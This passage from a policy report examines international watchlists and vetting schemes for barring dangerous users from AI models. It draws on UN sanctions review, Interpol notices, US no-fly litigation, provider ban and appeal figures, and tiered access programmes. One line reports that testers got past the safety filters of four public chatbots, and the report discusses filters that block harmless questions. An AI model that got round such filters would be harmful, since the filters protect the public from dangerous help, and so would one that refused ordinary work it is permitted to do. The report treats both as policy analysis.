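By March 2024 the committee had decided 100 requests this way and granted 70, removing 65 people and 28 organisations from the list, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson. It granted 65 of the first 88 requests (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2021) but only five of the next 12. Perhaps the proportion fell because governments had listed many of the early applicants hastily after September 2001, though 12 cases are too few to establish a trend.

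The success rate can't be treated as an error rate for the whole list, because people with a good case are more likely to apply. The Ombudsperson also considers whether someone belongs on the list now, so an applicant who has left al-Qaida can succeed even if the original listing was right. Still, seven in ten of the people who completed a review were removed, which makes it hard to be confident in the list.

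The Ombudsperson also depends on governments' cooperation. When one government said it would prevent him from meeting an applicant in person, he held the interview by video. People on the UN's other sanctions lists cannot use the Ombudsperson. The office is also small, and had accepted 111 applications since it opened (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024). A watchlist that AI providers applied to a billion users could produce that many complaints in a morning.

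### Interpol's notices

Interpol handles far more names than the UN committee because its member countries do not have to agree on each one. A red notice is a request to police worldwide to find a person and hold them for possible extradition. The requesting country must have an arrest warrant or a court judgment, and Interpol's staff review the request before publishing the notice. Each country decides whether to arrest someone because of a red notice, which is not an international arrest warrant.

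An AI watchlist would resemble the green notices Interpol uses to warn police, without requesting an arrest, that someone with a criminal history may threaten public safety. Each government could then decide whether its AI providers should refuse a listed person.

Interpol's constitution forbids it from getting involved in political, military, religious or racial matters. When a politician is accused of theft or a rebel is accused of murder, its staff have to judge whether the case is mainly political or mainly criminal. Some requests are obviously political. Peters & Peters' *Argentina seeks INTERPOL action linked to Falklands Sea Lion project* reports that Turkey asked for notices against Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, after Israeli forces intercepted a convoy of aid ships bound for Gaza. Interpol's staff may miss the politics, though, when a government accuses an obscure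 opponent of fraud.

Mistakes can do a lot of harm before anyone corrects them. In November 2018 Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer who had criticised Bahrain's government, on an Interpol red notice that Bahrain had requested. He had refugee status in Australia, and Interpol's policy barred notices against refugees at the request of the country they had fled. Interpol cancelled the notice within days, but Thailand held him for more than two months. China's notice against Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist whom it calls a terrorist, stayed in Interpol's files until 2018, long after Germany had granted him asylum.

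People who think Interpol has wrongly recorded them can complain to the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files. One of its two chambers decides these complaints, and the other supervises how Interpol handles data. The commission also does its own spot checks, but only three in the period described in a speech published by INTERPOL (2025). It mostly relies on people to find out about their own files and object.

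Interpol's commission considered five requests in 1986. It received 975 admissible ones in 2017 and a record 2,586 in 2024, according to Red Notice Law Journal (2026). Only 40% of the data it examined in 2024 complied with Interpol's rules, up from 26% in 2022, according to the commission's own figures as reported in *Breaking Down the Latest News from INTERPOL's CCF* by Grossman Young & Hammond, a law firm that works on such cases. As with the UN list, the people who complain are not a random sample, so this does not mean that 60% of all notices break the rules. The commission was also seriously behind because its budget and staff had not kept up with the number and complexity of its cases.

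Interpol is trying to improve. In November 2025 its member countries changed its data rules and the commission's statute (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules*, 2026). Three months later the European Criminal Bar Association, which represents defence lawyers, was still asking for reform. Its report, *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026), refers to "significant public concern about abuses of INTERPOL".

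Interpol could help AI providers in a less controversial way that doesn't require anyone to decide who is a terrorist. It already lets some airlines check passengers' passports against its database of lost and stolen documents. A provider that asked users for ID could do the same, which would catch some people using someone else's passport.

### A duty to keep watchlists, with no definition of a terrorist

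In December 2017 the Security Council took a different approach in Resolution 2396, ordering every country to "develop watch lists or databases of known and suspected terrorists" to screen travellers and conduct investigations. It also called on countries to share more data with each other and with Interpol.

The resolution does not define "terrorist", because governments have never agreed on a definition. They have been negotiating a general treaty on terrorism since the 1990s and still disagree about whether it should cover armies and people fighting a foreign occupation. Each country therefore fills its watchlist according to its own law. The resolution requires countries to respect human rights when they do this, but it created no body to check that they do.

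The civil liberties group Statewatch argues that the UN's requirement for states to keep terrorism watchlists gives repressive governments a tool and an excuse for repression. Niger's military government set up a terrorism database in 2024, citing UN obligations, and then took away the nationality of nine politicians from the government it had overthrown. India has used its no-fly list to stop Kashmiri journalists from travelling. Kenya put two human rights organisations on its terrorism list in 2015.

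Kenya did this two years before the resolution, so the UN cannot have caused it, and governments rarely need the UN's permission to punish their opponents. The Niger case supports Statewatch better, because the government cited its UN obligations as a reason. Statewatch's stronger point is that a false accusation matters more once other countries' border guards can see it. It would matter even more if AI providers could see it too.

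Statewatch also objects to how the detailed guidance came about. Much of it came from the Global Counterterrorism Forum, an informal group of governments that the US helped set up in 2011. The forum held at least 11 workshops and other events on watchlists between April 2018 and January 2020, then published a toolkit on how to run a watchlist. Parliaments had little chance to examine any of this. A former US counterterrorism coordinator said approvingly that the resolution "internationalizes" American policies and practices.

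An equivalent resolution on AI would be fairly easy to pass because it would leave open the hard question of who counts as dangerous. Governments could all vote to keep dangerous people away from AGI while each had different people in mind.

### Whom the proposed AI bodies would control

Most plans for an international AI body are about the companies and governments that build AI. They have little to say about users.

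In a follow-up survey during the last six weeks of 2023, the Millennium Project asked people to rate five ways of governing AGI, and 229 people answered at least one question. The highest-rated model was a body run jointly by governments, companies, academics and non-profits, with specialised AI systems doing much of the monitoring. It was rated effective or highly effective by 51%, while 47% gave those ratings to a UN AGI agency that shared some of its work with existing UN bodies and the World Trade Organization.

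These numbers only weakly support either. The Millennium Project recruited respondents through its own network, and they rated each model separately, so the same person could approve of all five. A model in which nobody owns AGI, much as nobody owns the internet, got 45%. No watchlist could work under that model, because there would be no provider to refuse anyone access.

The UN agency in the survey would certify countries' systems for licensing AGI, and the countries would license the developers. Its one power that resembles a watchlist would be to work with governments to cut off "serious repeat offenders" from chips and electricity. The report does not say how the agency would identify them, but cutting off electricity on that scale would punish data centres rather than someone with a laptop. The recommendations for users are mostly to keep records of what an AGI does and not to use it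 to manipulate people.

In 2025 a panel of experts made similar proposals to the UN. The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of its former presidents, had asked Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project to form and chair the panel. Its members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue, according to the Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. The panel recommended a global observatory for AGI, a certification system, a UN convention and a study of whether to create a UN agency. These measures would affect developers and governments. The panel worried about terrorists using AGI but did not propose a way to identify them.

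The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, has drafted a much stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the US and China, that would prohibit training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring. The coalition would also track AI chips and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

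The treaty would control developers, chip owners and some researchers. Inspectors would check whether a data centre was training a new model or running an old one, not who was sending it questions. People could keep using existing AI. The coalition might impose visa bans on those who broke the agreement, which would require a list of names, but that list would contain people who build forbidden AI. If the treaty worked, nobody would build ASI, so there would be no need to bar bad actors from it.

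The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, opened for signature in 2024, is the only treaty on AI that countries have signed. It commits governments to ensuring that their use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which might limit a watchlist. But governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and most would describe a watchlist that way.

The UN's present AI bodies, both created by the General Assembly in August 2025, could not run a list either. A scientific panel of 40 experts summarises research on AI each year, but it is not allowed to tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and others compare their approaches. Neither can license a model, inspect a company or order a company to refuse a customer.

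The Security Council could order every country to make its providers refuse service to people on a list. The US and China, where the leading developers are, can each veto such an order, so it would pass only if both accepted it.

### Three ways to design an international list

An international body could decide who is on the list. Governments could instead sign a treaty to recognise each other's lists, or keep separate lists that an international auditor checks against a common standard.

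| | One central list | National lists recognised by treaty | Separate lists with an international auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement over names | Members must agree on every name | Members agree once, on the treaty, then argue about exceptions | Members agree only on the standard |
| Access to intelligence | Poor, because governments hold back their best evidence | Good for the government that lists someone, but others must trust it | Good for each list-keeper, though it may keep files from the auditor |
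| Enforcement | Strong on paper, if the Security Council orders it | Strong among members and absent elsewhere | Weak, because the auditor can mainly criticise |
| Resistance to political use | Good against one government, poor against a deal between powerful ones | Poor if recognition is automatic, better if members can refuse | Moderate, because a bad list stays in force at home |
| Speed | Months or years | Hours or days | Hours or days to list someone, and perhaps years to find a mistake |

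The main attraction of a central list is that it would contain few people whom only one government wanted there. But the same rule that keeps dissidents off the list also keeps off terrorists with powerful friends, as Azhar's case showed. Governments may also trade names. In August 2026 an Indian diplomat told the Security Council that countries must not use their membership to "legitimise" terrorists by getting them off sanctions lists, according to The New Indian Express' *Council membership must not be used to 'legitimise' terrorists* (2026). Her warning suggests that not everyone thinks these decisions are based on evidence.

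A narrower ground for listing would help. In 2004 the Security Council adopted resolution 1540, which obliges every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups but does not create a list of names. An AI watchlist limited to people who had tried to get such weapons would avoid the argument over who is a terrorist and cover the danger that most worries Shah and colleagues. Governments would still argue about the evidence in particular cases.

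Fewer members would help too. The US and China could keep a joint list of people they both want to stop, and together they could enforce it on nearly all the leading closed models. Scher and colleagues give their treaty a governing council that starts with just these two countries, partly because a smaller group can change the rules faster. But other countries would have no say in who was listed.

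**Treaty recognition** would be much faster but easier to abuse. If 100 governments joined and each listed 50 of its political opponents, providers everywhere would have to refuse 5,000 innocent people, about 15 times the number of entries on the UN's al-Qaida list.

European countries already do something similar at their borders. A country in the Schengen area can record a foreigner as a security risk in a shared database, and the others will normally refuse to let that person in. In August 2018 Belgium deported Lyudmila Kozlovska, a Ukrainian activist, because Poland had entered her in the database. She had criticised Poland's government, which said it was concerned about her foundation's finances. Germany let her in the next month on a German visa. Disputes like this would be far more common under a treaty that included China, Russia and the US than they are among a group of mostly democratic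 neighbours. Any such treaty should let each country ignore entries it considers political.

**An international auditor** looks the most achievable, because governments could keep their secrets and their control. The Financial Action Task Force is a reasonable model. This intergovernmental body sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, and it sends assessors to check compliance. It also publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Being listed makes foreign banks cautious about dealing with a country, so governments try hard to get off the list. An AI auditor could announce that a country's watchlist did not meet the standard, and other countries could tell their providers to ignore that watchlist.

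Unlike the Task Force, an AI auditor would have to examine whether particular people belong on a list. The auditor could take a random sample of entries and ask to see the evidence for each. If a list had 10,000 names and 5% of them had no proper basis, a sample of 100 would contain about five bad entries, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.6%. The auditor could therefore discover that a list was unreliable without reading every file. But intelligence agencies could refuse to provide the files it asked for, or remove embarrassing entries before the visit.

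Standards can also do harm. Some governments have used the Task Force's rules on terrorist financing to justify restricting charities that criticise them. A standard that required every country to keep an AI watchlist might produce more bad lists than it corrected, which is Statewatch's complaint about resolution 2396. A safer standard would require audits of any existing list without requiring countries to have one.

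### One dissident under each design

Suppose a journalist reports that police killed people at a protest, and her government puts her on its terrorism list. She gets asylum in Germany, where she uses an American company's AI model to translate documents and search court records. Her government wants her to lose access.

With a central list, a government that wanted to list an opponent would have to persuade every member of the committee. The US would probably object, and Germany would if it had a seat, so she would stay off the list. She would be less safe if her government had something to offer, because a country that wanted its own enemies listed might drop its objection in return, and nobody outside the committee would know why. If she were listed, she would lose access to every provider in every country, and a later government at home could not remove her without the committee's agreement.

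If recognition were automatic, the American company would have to refuse her within hours of her government adding her name, even though Germany had already examined her case and granted her asylum. If the treaty let countries reject an entry, Germany could reject hers, but the American company would still have to know whether to follow Germany, where she lives, or the US, where its servers are. The treaty could let the country where the user lives decide, but a provider often does not know for certain where a user lives, and one that faced heavy penalties might refuse her anyway.

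If an international body audited the list, her government could make its own providers refuse her but would have no direct power over the American company. The auditor might eventually sample the list, find several journalists on it and say so publicly, but her government could reply that the evidence was secret.

It could also get around the system by privately telling the US that she was a terrorist. According to Statewatch, the US terrorism database can include information from foreign governments. An American official who knew nothing about the protest might believe the accusation and nominate her for the US list, even if that list had done well in its last audit. She would then lose her access because of the American entry, and the auditor would learn where the accusation came from only if her file was in the sample and the US agreed to show it.

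## Notice, appeal and removal

Any watchlist will include some people by mistake, and they can correct the mistake only if they know they are listed and why. US courts have considered for more than a decade how much the government must tell people on its terrorist watchlist. AI companies already receive hundreds of thousands of appeals against bans, and they work under far fewer rules than the government does.

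### What a fair procedure contains

| Element | What it does for a listed person | What secrecy could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | They know there is a decision to challenge | A real offender may destroy evidence or change accounts |
| Reasons | They can see where the mistake is | The details may expose an informant or show how a provider detects misuse |
| A chance to answer | They can supply facts that officials never had | An offender can invent a story that fits the evidence |
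| An independent decision-maker | The person deciding has no earlier decision to defend | More people see the secrets, and foreign agencies may stop sharing them |
| A deadline | A mistake does limited damage | Officials may need months to get a source's permission to release something |
| An expiry date | An old suspicion cannot last for ever | An offender knows when to try again |

Officially notifying people that they are listed gives real offenders little extra warning, because they discover that something is wrong as soon as a provider refuses them. A provider could disguise the refusal by giving listed users worse answers, but an innocent user might rely on those answers. Sergio Ramirez learned of TransUnion's mistake because a car salesman told him about the alert.

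Users whom a provider monitors without refusing them service have no reason to suspect it, and telling them would defeat the purpose. The best available safeguard is probably for someone outside the company to check a sample of the files.

Giving reasons is the hardest part. An innocent user can respond if the list-keeper tells them that someone used their account on 4 May to ask about spreading ricin. But if the list-keeper adds that the fifth question set off an automated filter, an offender learns how to word the next attempt. The list-keeper can usually disclose what was asked without revealing how it was detected, but if the evidence came from an informant, even a date might identify the informant.

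### *Latif v. Holder* and the old US procedure

Thirteen US citizens sued the government after airlines refused to let them board. One of them, a former marine named Ayman Latif, could not fly home from Egypt for about four months in 2010. He missed the medical evaluations he needed to keep his disability benefits and lost $899 a month. Another plaintiff, an army veteran named Raymond Knaeble, lost a job offer in Qatar and spent 12 days getting from Colombia to California.

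Each of them applied to the government's redress programme for travellers and got a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on a list. They could have gone to an appeals court, but the government would have shown its evidence only to the judges.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, in *Latif v. Holder* (2014), applied a standard test that weighs three things:

- how much the person stands to lose;
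- how likely the procedure is to make a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help;
- the government's interests, including the cost of those safeguards.

Judge Anna Brown found that the first two factors strongly favoured the travellers and the third strongly favoured the government. She ruled for the travellers because officials needed only reasonable suspicion to list someone and heard only one side. An innocent person who could easily explain the evidence might have no way of knowing what it was.

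In 2004, officials put a woman named Ibrahim on the No Fly List by mistake. They soon took her off, but the government revoked her student visa in 2005 and did not discover the original mistake until 2013.

The judge ordered the government to tell the thirteen travellers whether they were on the list and why, in enough detail for them to respond. The government could write an unclassified summary or show the secret reasons to a lawyer with security clearance. It could withhold the reasons altogether only after considering the particular case, and a court could review that decision. The travellers had asked for notice only after an airline refused them, so the ruling did not require the government to warn anyone in advance.

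Since 2015, citizens and permanent residents whom an airline has refused to board have received a letter confirming that they are on the No Fly List. If they ask for more, a second letter gives the criterion they met and, where the government thinks it safe, a summary of the evidence. They can reply in writing, and the head of the TSA makes the final decision.

This is an improvement, but the second letter can contain very little. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in *Fahmi Moharam v. TSA* (2025), Moharam, a US and Yemeni citizen, could not board a flight home from Saudi Arabia in October 2017. He asked for the reasons in March 2018. Twenty-three months later, the government told him it had concerns about his "activities" in Yemen between 2011 and 2017 but did not specify them. He said he had gone there to see his family and study religion. The TSA would not show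 the evidence to his lawyer, who had top-secret clearance. In June 2022, it made its final decision to keep him on the list.

The ACLU, which represented the Latif travellers, argued in *Kashem, et al. v. Barr, et al* that the new procedure still denied them meaningful notice, evidence and a hearing. A federal appeals court upheld the procedure in 2019. According to the ACLU (2019), the four men who brought that appeal had by then each been unable to fly for more than nine years, and none had ever been charged with a crime.

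### *Elhady v. Kable* and the limits of the right

Unlike the Latif travellers, the 23 people in the next case could fly, but they believed they were on the wider watchlist because officials kept stopping them. Most complained of delays, though one said border officers had held him in a freezing room until he passed out.

In *Anas Elhady v. Charles Kable, IV* (2021), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed a lower court's ruling that the plaintiffs deserved a better procedure. It held that the Constitution guarantees a fair procedure only when the government takes away a protected liberty, and that delays, typically of about an hour at an airport, did not qualify. Damage to the plaintiffs' reputations did not qualify either, because the government does not publish who is on the list. People could still sue over a particular incident, but the court would not redesign the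 whole system.

*Elhady Reversed*, an essay in the George Washington Law Review, argues that judges defer too readily to claims of national security and so underestimate the harm to people on the list. Under the ruling, people must show serious harm from being listed before they have a right to learn whether they are listed.

According to a summary of *Elhady v. Kable* (2021), the court noted that the government's watchlist does not force private companies to deny anyone anything, whereas the purpose of an AI watchlist is to force companies to refuse people. An AI provider would probably be safe under this ruling if it only monitored people on a government's list, but it might not be if it refused them.

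According to figures from the case, the redress programme receives about 15,000 complete inquiries a year. Of these, 98% come from people with no connection to anyone on the watchlist, and the other 300 or so come from people who match an entry. About 35 full-time staff handle the reviews. If they worked only on those 300 cases, each would have about nine a year, so careful review is practical for a short list but not for millions of bans.

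The government doesn't tell the other 98% that they are not on the watchlist. It fears that a terrorist group could have its members apply, then use the unlisted ones for an attack. Secrecy would protect an AI list less, because the group's members could find out whether they were listed by trying to open accounts.

### *FBI v. Fikre* and removal during a lawsuit

Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, went to Sudan on business in 2009. He says two FBI agents told him he was on the No Fly List, questioned him about his mosque in Portland, and offered to help get him off the list if he became an informant. He says he refused, and that the United Arab Emirates later detained him for 106 days at the FBI's request. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

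Yonas Fikre sued in 2013 over his placement on the U.S. No Fly List. The government removed him three years later, said it would not put him back "based on the currently available information", and asked the court to dismiss the case. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused to end the case, because the government's promise did not rule out listing him again if he repeated the conduct that had put him on the list. He did not know what that conduct was.

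At the hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch asked why the government could not show the judge enough of the secret information in a secure room, or even show it to a lawyer with clearance. A letter from the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) quotes the exchange. The ruling did not settle the question, and two justices wrote separately that the ruling did not generally require the government to reveal classified information.

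Fikre's lawyer, Gadeir Abbas, accuses the FBI of removing people who sue so that no court can examine the list, according to Papers, Please!'s *Unanimous Supreme Court rules that no-fly case can go forward*. Six weeks after the Fikre ruling, the government also removed Moharam and made him the same promise it had made Fikre. Moharam's case still ended in April 2025, when the D.C. appeals court held that he had asked it only to set aside the TSA's decision, which no longer had any effect. Fikre had also asked for an order controlling what the government could do next.

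In August 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit followed Fikre and revived the claims of Saadiq Long, an air force veteran who drives trucks. He was no longer on the No Fly List but was still on the wider watchlist, and the TSA had provisionally refused him the credentials to enter secure ports and carry hazardous materials. In *Long v. Bondi*, the court held that this was enough of an injury for him to sue, but did not decide whether he should win. Someone who lost work because of an AI watchlist could make a similar argument.

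In June 2025 a judge dismissed Fikre's challenge to the No Fly List as a whole but let him continue with the claims about his own treatment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Fikre v. Federal Bureau of Investigation*. The case was still open in mid-2026, 13 years after he brought it. The courts have established that listed people have some rights, but lawsuits are far too slow to be the main way of correcting mistakes.

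### How AI companies handle appeals

Anthropic has published the best public figures. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for July to December 2025. The July 2026 edition lists much larger numbers for January to June 2026. The first two rows below come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the 2025 edition of *System Trust and Reporting*.

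| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the latest period, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain why. It may have automatically closed huge numbers of fraudulent accounts and mistakenly banned more ordinary users in the process, or its reviewers may have become more lenient.

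To appeal a ban, a user has to log in with the banned account and fill in a form, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. They can also delete the account and, in most cases, export their data. Anthropic sets no deadline for its reply and warns that replies are slower than usual. A person on the watchlist whom Anthropic refused at sign-up couldn't use this form, because they would have no account to log in with.

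According to *Public Data*, a campaign page by No AI Lockout, OpenAI takes appeals through its support service but publishes no comparable figures. The page also cites Google's statement that it resolves 99% of appeals against suspended advertising accounts within 24 hours. Google was promoting its own service, and a suspended advertiser is usually a simpler case than a suspected poisoner, but the figure suggests that large companies can answer appeals quickly when they want to.

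### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Anthropic's 1,700 ban reversals in late 2025 equaled 3.3% of appeals and 0.12% of bans. Neither percentage measures the share of bans that were mistakes.

The holders of more than 96% of banned accounts never appealed. Some were resellers who had thousands of other accounts and were unlikely to appeal. Others may have been innocent people who gave up or moved to another company. Like the people who complain to the UN Ombudsperson or Interpol's commission, those who appeal are not a random sample.

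Appeal decisions can also be wrong. A user who doesn't know why they were banned may leave out the fact that would clear them. A reviewer may restore a correctly banned account out of leniency.

The number of accounts Anthropic wrongly banned is very uncertain. If the 42,000 bans it reversed in early 2026 were its only mistakes, it wrongly banned 0.4% of the accounts it closed. If the bans that weren't appealed were mistaken as often as those that were, 10.6% of the time, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true number could lie outside that range.

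A random sample of bans would give a much better estimate of the error rate than a count of successful appeals. Suppose independent reviewers examined 1,000 randomly chosen bans, whether or not anyone had appealed, and found 20 mistakes. The error rate would then probably be between 1% and 3%. A list-keeper should publish an estimate like this every year, because counting successful appeals makes a list look more accurate when appealing is harder.

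### Whether a lifetime bar could be fair

A ban from one chatbot is a nuisance today, because the user can switch to another. A watchlist would remove that option. If AGI became the normal way to do office work, study or apply for public services, someone refused by every provider would be at a serious disadvantage.

Nobody seems to have measured how much an AI watchlist would harm a person on it, but the no-fly cases suggest that the harm would reach other parts of their life and people they know. Latif lost benefits because he couldn't attend an appointment. Long says that a trucking company dismissed him after the FBI contacted it. Statewatch describes Aswad Khan, who refused to become an FBI informant and believes the government then put him on its watchlist. US border officials questioned his friends and even social media contacts he barely knew, and he called his situation a "virtual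 prison". An employer might similarly avoid hiring someone on an AI watchlist for fear of losing its own account.

The case for a lifetime bar is strongest for someone who has tried to kill a huge number of people. If access to AGI gave him a one-in-10,000 chance of killing 100,000 people, the expected toll would be ten deaths, which outweighs the harm to his career. That risk justifies denying him help with pathogens, but it isn't a reason to deny him help with ordinary tasks such as filling in a tax return.

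The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017). North Carolina had made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social networks that children could join. The court struck down the law because it cut people off from far too much lawful speech, though it said a state could ban specific conduct, such as contacting a child. No court seems to have recognised a right to use AI, but a law excluding someone from every AI model would invite the same objection.

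If the bar covered only dangerous capabilities, most people listed by mistake would lose very little and could keep working while they appealed. A microbiologist would lose much more, possibly including their job. The bar would also block some harmless questions, as Anthropic's new filter for Fable did.

If providers cannot separate an AGI's dangerous help from its ordinary help, they could still let a listed person use the model under a verified identity and have someone review the conversations. That is a serious loss of privacy, but most people would prefer it to exclusion.

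A lifetime bar from all use of AGI would almost never be proportionate. A long bar on help with weapons could be proportionate if an independent reviewer reconsiders it every few years, because a decision made about someone at 25 may no longer fit them at 60.

### A model procedure

If a provider confuses a user with a listed person, the user needs only an identity check, which should take no more than two days. Someone who is on the list needs a fuller procedure. The time limits here are illustrative.

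| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The provider tells the person that they are listed, on what ground and what it has blocked | The day of the first refusal, unless a judge allows up to 14 days' delay because the police are about to act |
| The list-keeper sends a summary of the reasons and appoints an advocate with security clearance, who sees the whole file | 7 days after the person appeals |
| The person answers | 30 days, or longer if they ask |
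| A panel that had no part in the listing decides | 14 days after the answer, which a judge can extend once by 30 days |
| Every provider applies the correction and confirms that it has done so | 24 hours after the decision |
| The person can take an unfavourable decision to court | 60 days |
| The entry expires | Two years, if it relies on chats |

If the panel missed its deadline, the entry would lapse. Without some penalty for delay, a busy list-keeper could leave people waiting for years, as happened to Moharam. A lapse might occasionally restore access to someone dangerous, so a judge could grant one extension. The advocate would be an imperfect substitute for seeing the evidence oneself, because they could not discuss the secret parts with the person they represented.

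Suppose a thief takes over the chatbot account of Nadia, a hospital pharmacist, and uses it to plan a nerve agent attack on a railway station. The account has passed an identity check, and the thief connects through a computer in her city. Nadia has often asked about lethal doses for her work, so the thief's conversations look like hers. Two outside reviewers find clear and convincing evidence of intent, and the list-keeper adds her name to the watchlist.

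**On day 0**, Nadia asks another company's model about a drug interaction. It refuses, and the company tells her that she is on the watchlist because of conversations with an AI model. The company has blocked only help with chemistry and biology. She appeals the next day.

**Day 6.** According to the summary, someone used her account between 2 and 9 March to plan a nerve agent attack. The summary does not include how the provider noticed. Nadia remembers that someone stole her phone on 1 March.

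**Day 9.** She sends the police report of the theft and her hospital's staff rota, which shows she was on duty during several of the conversations. Her advocate reads the secret part of the file and finds that the dangerous questions all came from a device that had never been used with the account before.

On day 20, the panel removes her from the list. By the next day, every provider has restored her access and confirmed that it has deleted the entry. She has gone three weeks without a tool she uses at work, and the list-keeper should compensate her for any pay she lost.

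Under the old US procedure, Nadia would have received a letter that neither confirmed nor denied anything. She would probably have guessed that her questions about lethal doses were the problem and sent proof that she was a pharmacist. This proof would not have answered the accusation, and might have made her look more capable of carrying out the attack. The list-keeper would have gone on believing it had the right person, and nobody would have been looking for the thief.

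## Vetting users in instead of listing them out

A watchlist gives strangers access unless the list-keeper has evidence against them, while an allowlist denies them access until they show a good reason for it. AI companies use allowlists only for the most dangerous kinds of help. Everyone gets a model that blocks such help, and people who need it for their work can apply for a version with fewer blocks. Shah and colleagues suggested something similar in 2025, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now do this for cybersecurity and biology.

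### Who has to prove what

An allowlist can stop first-time attackers whom a watchlist might miss, because applicants have to justify their access. A person with no laboratory, employer or research project will struggle to explain why they need help with a pathogen, and the provider can refuse them without deciding whether they are dangerous.

An allowlist also makes ban evasion harder. A watchlist would admit a banned user who comes back under a false name, because they look like a new customer. To get past an allowlist, they would have to steal or borrow an approved account, or get approved under the false name.

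A provider that vets users will refuse many honest people who have good reasons for access but can't prove them. But these people can still use the general model, so they lose less than someone whom every provider refuses outright.

The earlier example, in which a watchlist stopped 60 of 1,000 would-be attackers, allows a rough comparison. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 have suitable jobs or get hold of an approved account, so an allowlist keeps out 900. Half of those trick the public model into helping them anyway, and half of the remaining 450 find a good enough substitute elsewhere. The allowlist stops 225:

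*0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225, or 22.5%.*

These shares are guesses too, and the result depends heavily on how well the public model's filters work. If the filters held back only about 13% of the 900, the allowlist would do no better than the watchlist.

Evidence on the filters is mixed. GAO's testers got past the filters on four public chatbots. Anthropic tested the newer cybersecurity filters on Fable 5.1, had outside organisations test them too, and reports no sign of a jailbreak of critical severity. But Anthropic is judging its own product, and a filter that stops hacking requests may not stop questions about poison.

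### Anthropic's two versions of one model

According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, anyone can use Fable, the version of Mythos with stronger safeguards, to look for flaws in software. If a user asks it to write code that exploits a flaw, or to test a network by breaking into it, the system passes the request to one of Anthropic's Opus models. It does the same with life sciences research questions. Ordinary medical and school biology questions are supposed to stay with Fable, and Anthropic says its filters now interrupt harmless ones 85% less often than when Fable 5 came out.

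The restrictions seem to have little effect on most users. On a set of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. But an average like this doesn't show the effect on a virologist, whose everyday questions may be the ones the filters catch.

Mythos 5.2 is open only to users whom Anthropic has vetted through one of two programmes. Anthropic developed the first, for life scientists, with the US government. Its *Cyber Verification Program* describes the second, which has three levels, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. To apply, an organisation describes its security work, gives details about itself and the person applying, and confirms that it has the required security controls. Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days. Independent researchers can apply only for Defense Access. Anthropic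 and the US government together review in depth every organisation that applies for Specialized Access.

Anthropic may refuse an applicant because:

- its main business is not defending computer systems;
- Anthropic cannot confirm who it is or what it does;
- someone could divert the model's abilities, or force the organisation to hand over access;
- it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers, which calls for more caution.

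None of these reasons requires evidence that the applicant has done anything wrong. A security firm with a clean record could fail vetting because its government might compel it to share access.

Anthropic normally keeps approved users' data to look for misuse, and it can later narrow or withdraw their access. Approved organisations cannot let their own customers use the model directly, which addresses the problem of resellers. They can apply to have their staff run it on a customer's behalf, as long as the customer never prompts it or sees its raw output.

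### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI launched its scheme in February 2026 with OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and has since made it part of a set of security products called Daybreak. As OpenAI describes it, there are three levels:

| Level | Who can have it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Everyone | Help with tasks such as reviewing and patching code, under the usual safeguards |
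| Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, for work such as analysing malware |
| Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on the strongest general models, and access to specialised cyber models |

As models get stronger, fewer people get access to the versions that refuse less. Astra was the first model to reach what OpenAI calls its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and the company planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, requires separate approval even for Red customers. OpenAI told reporters that GPT-6 had found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser and developed exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, according to Johnson's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better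 performance — and safety guardrails* (2026).

Anyone who wants Blue access must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and pass an identity check. They also need a physical security key, a small device that confirms their identity when they log in. The key makes it much harder for a thief in another country to use an approved account, though the owner could still give the key to a friend.

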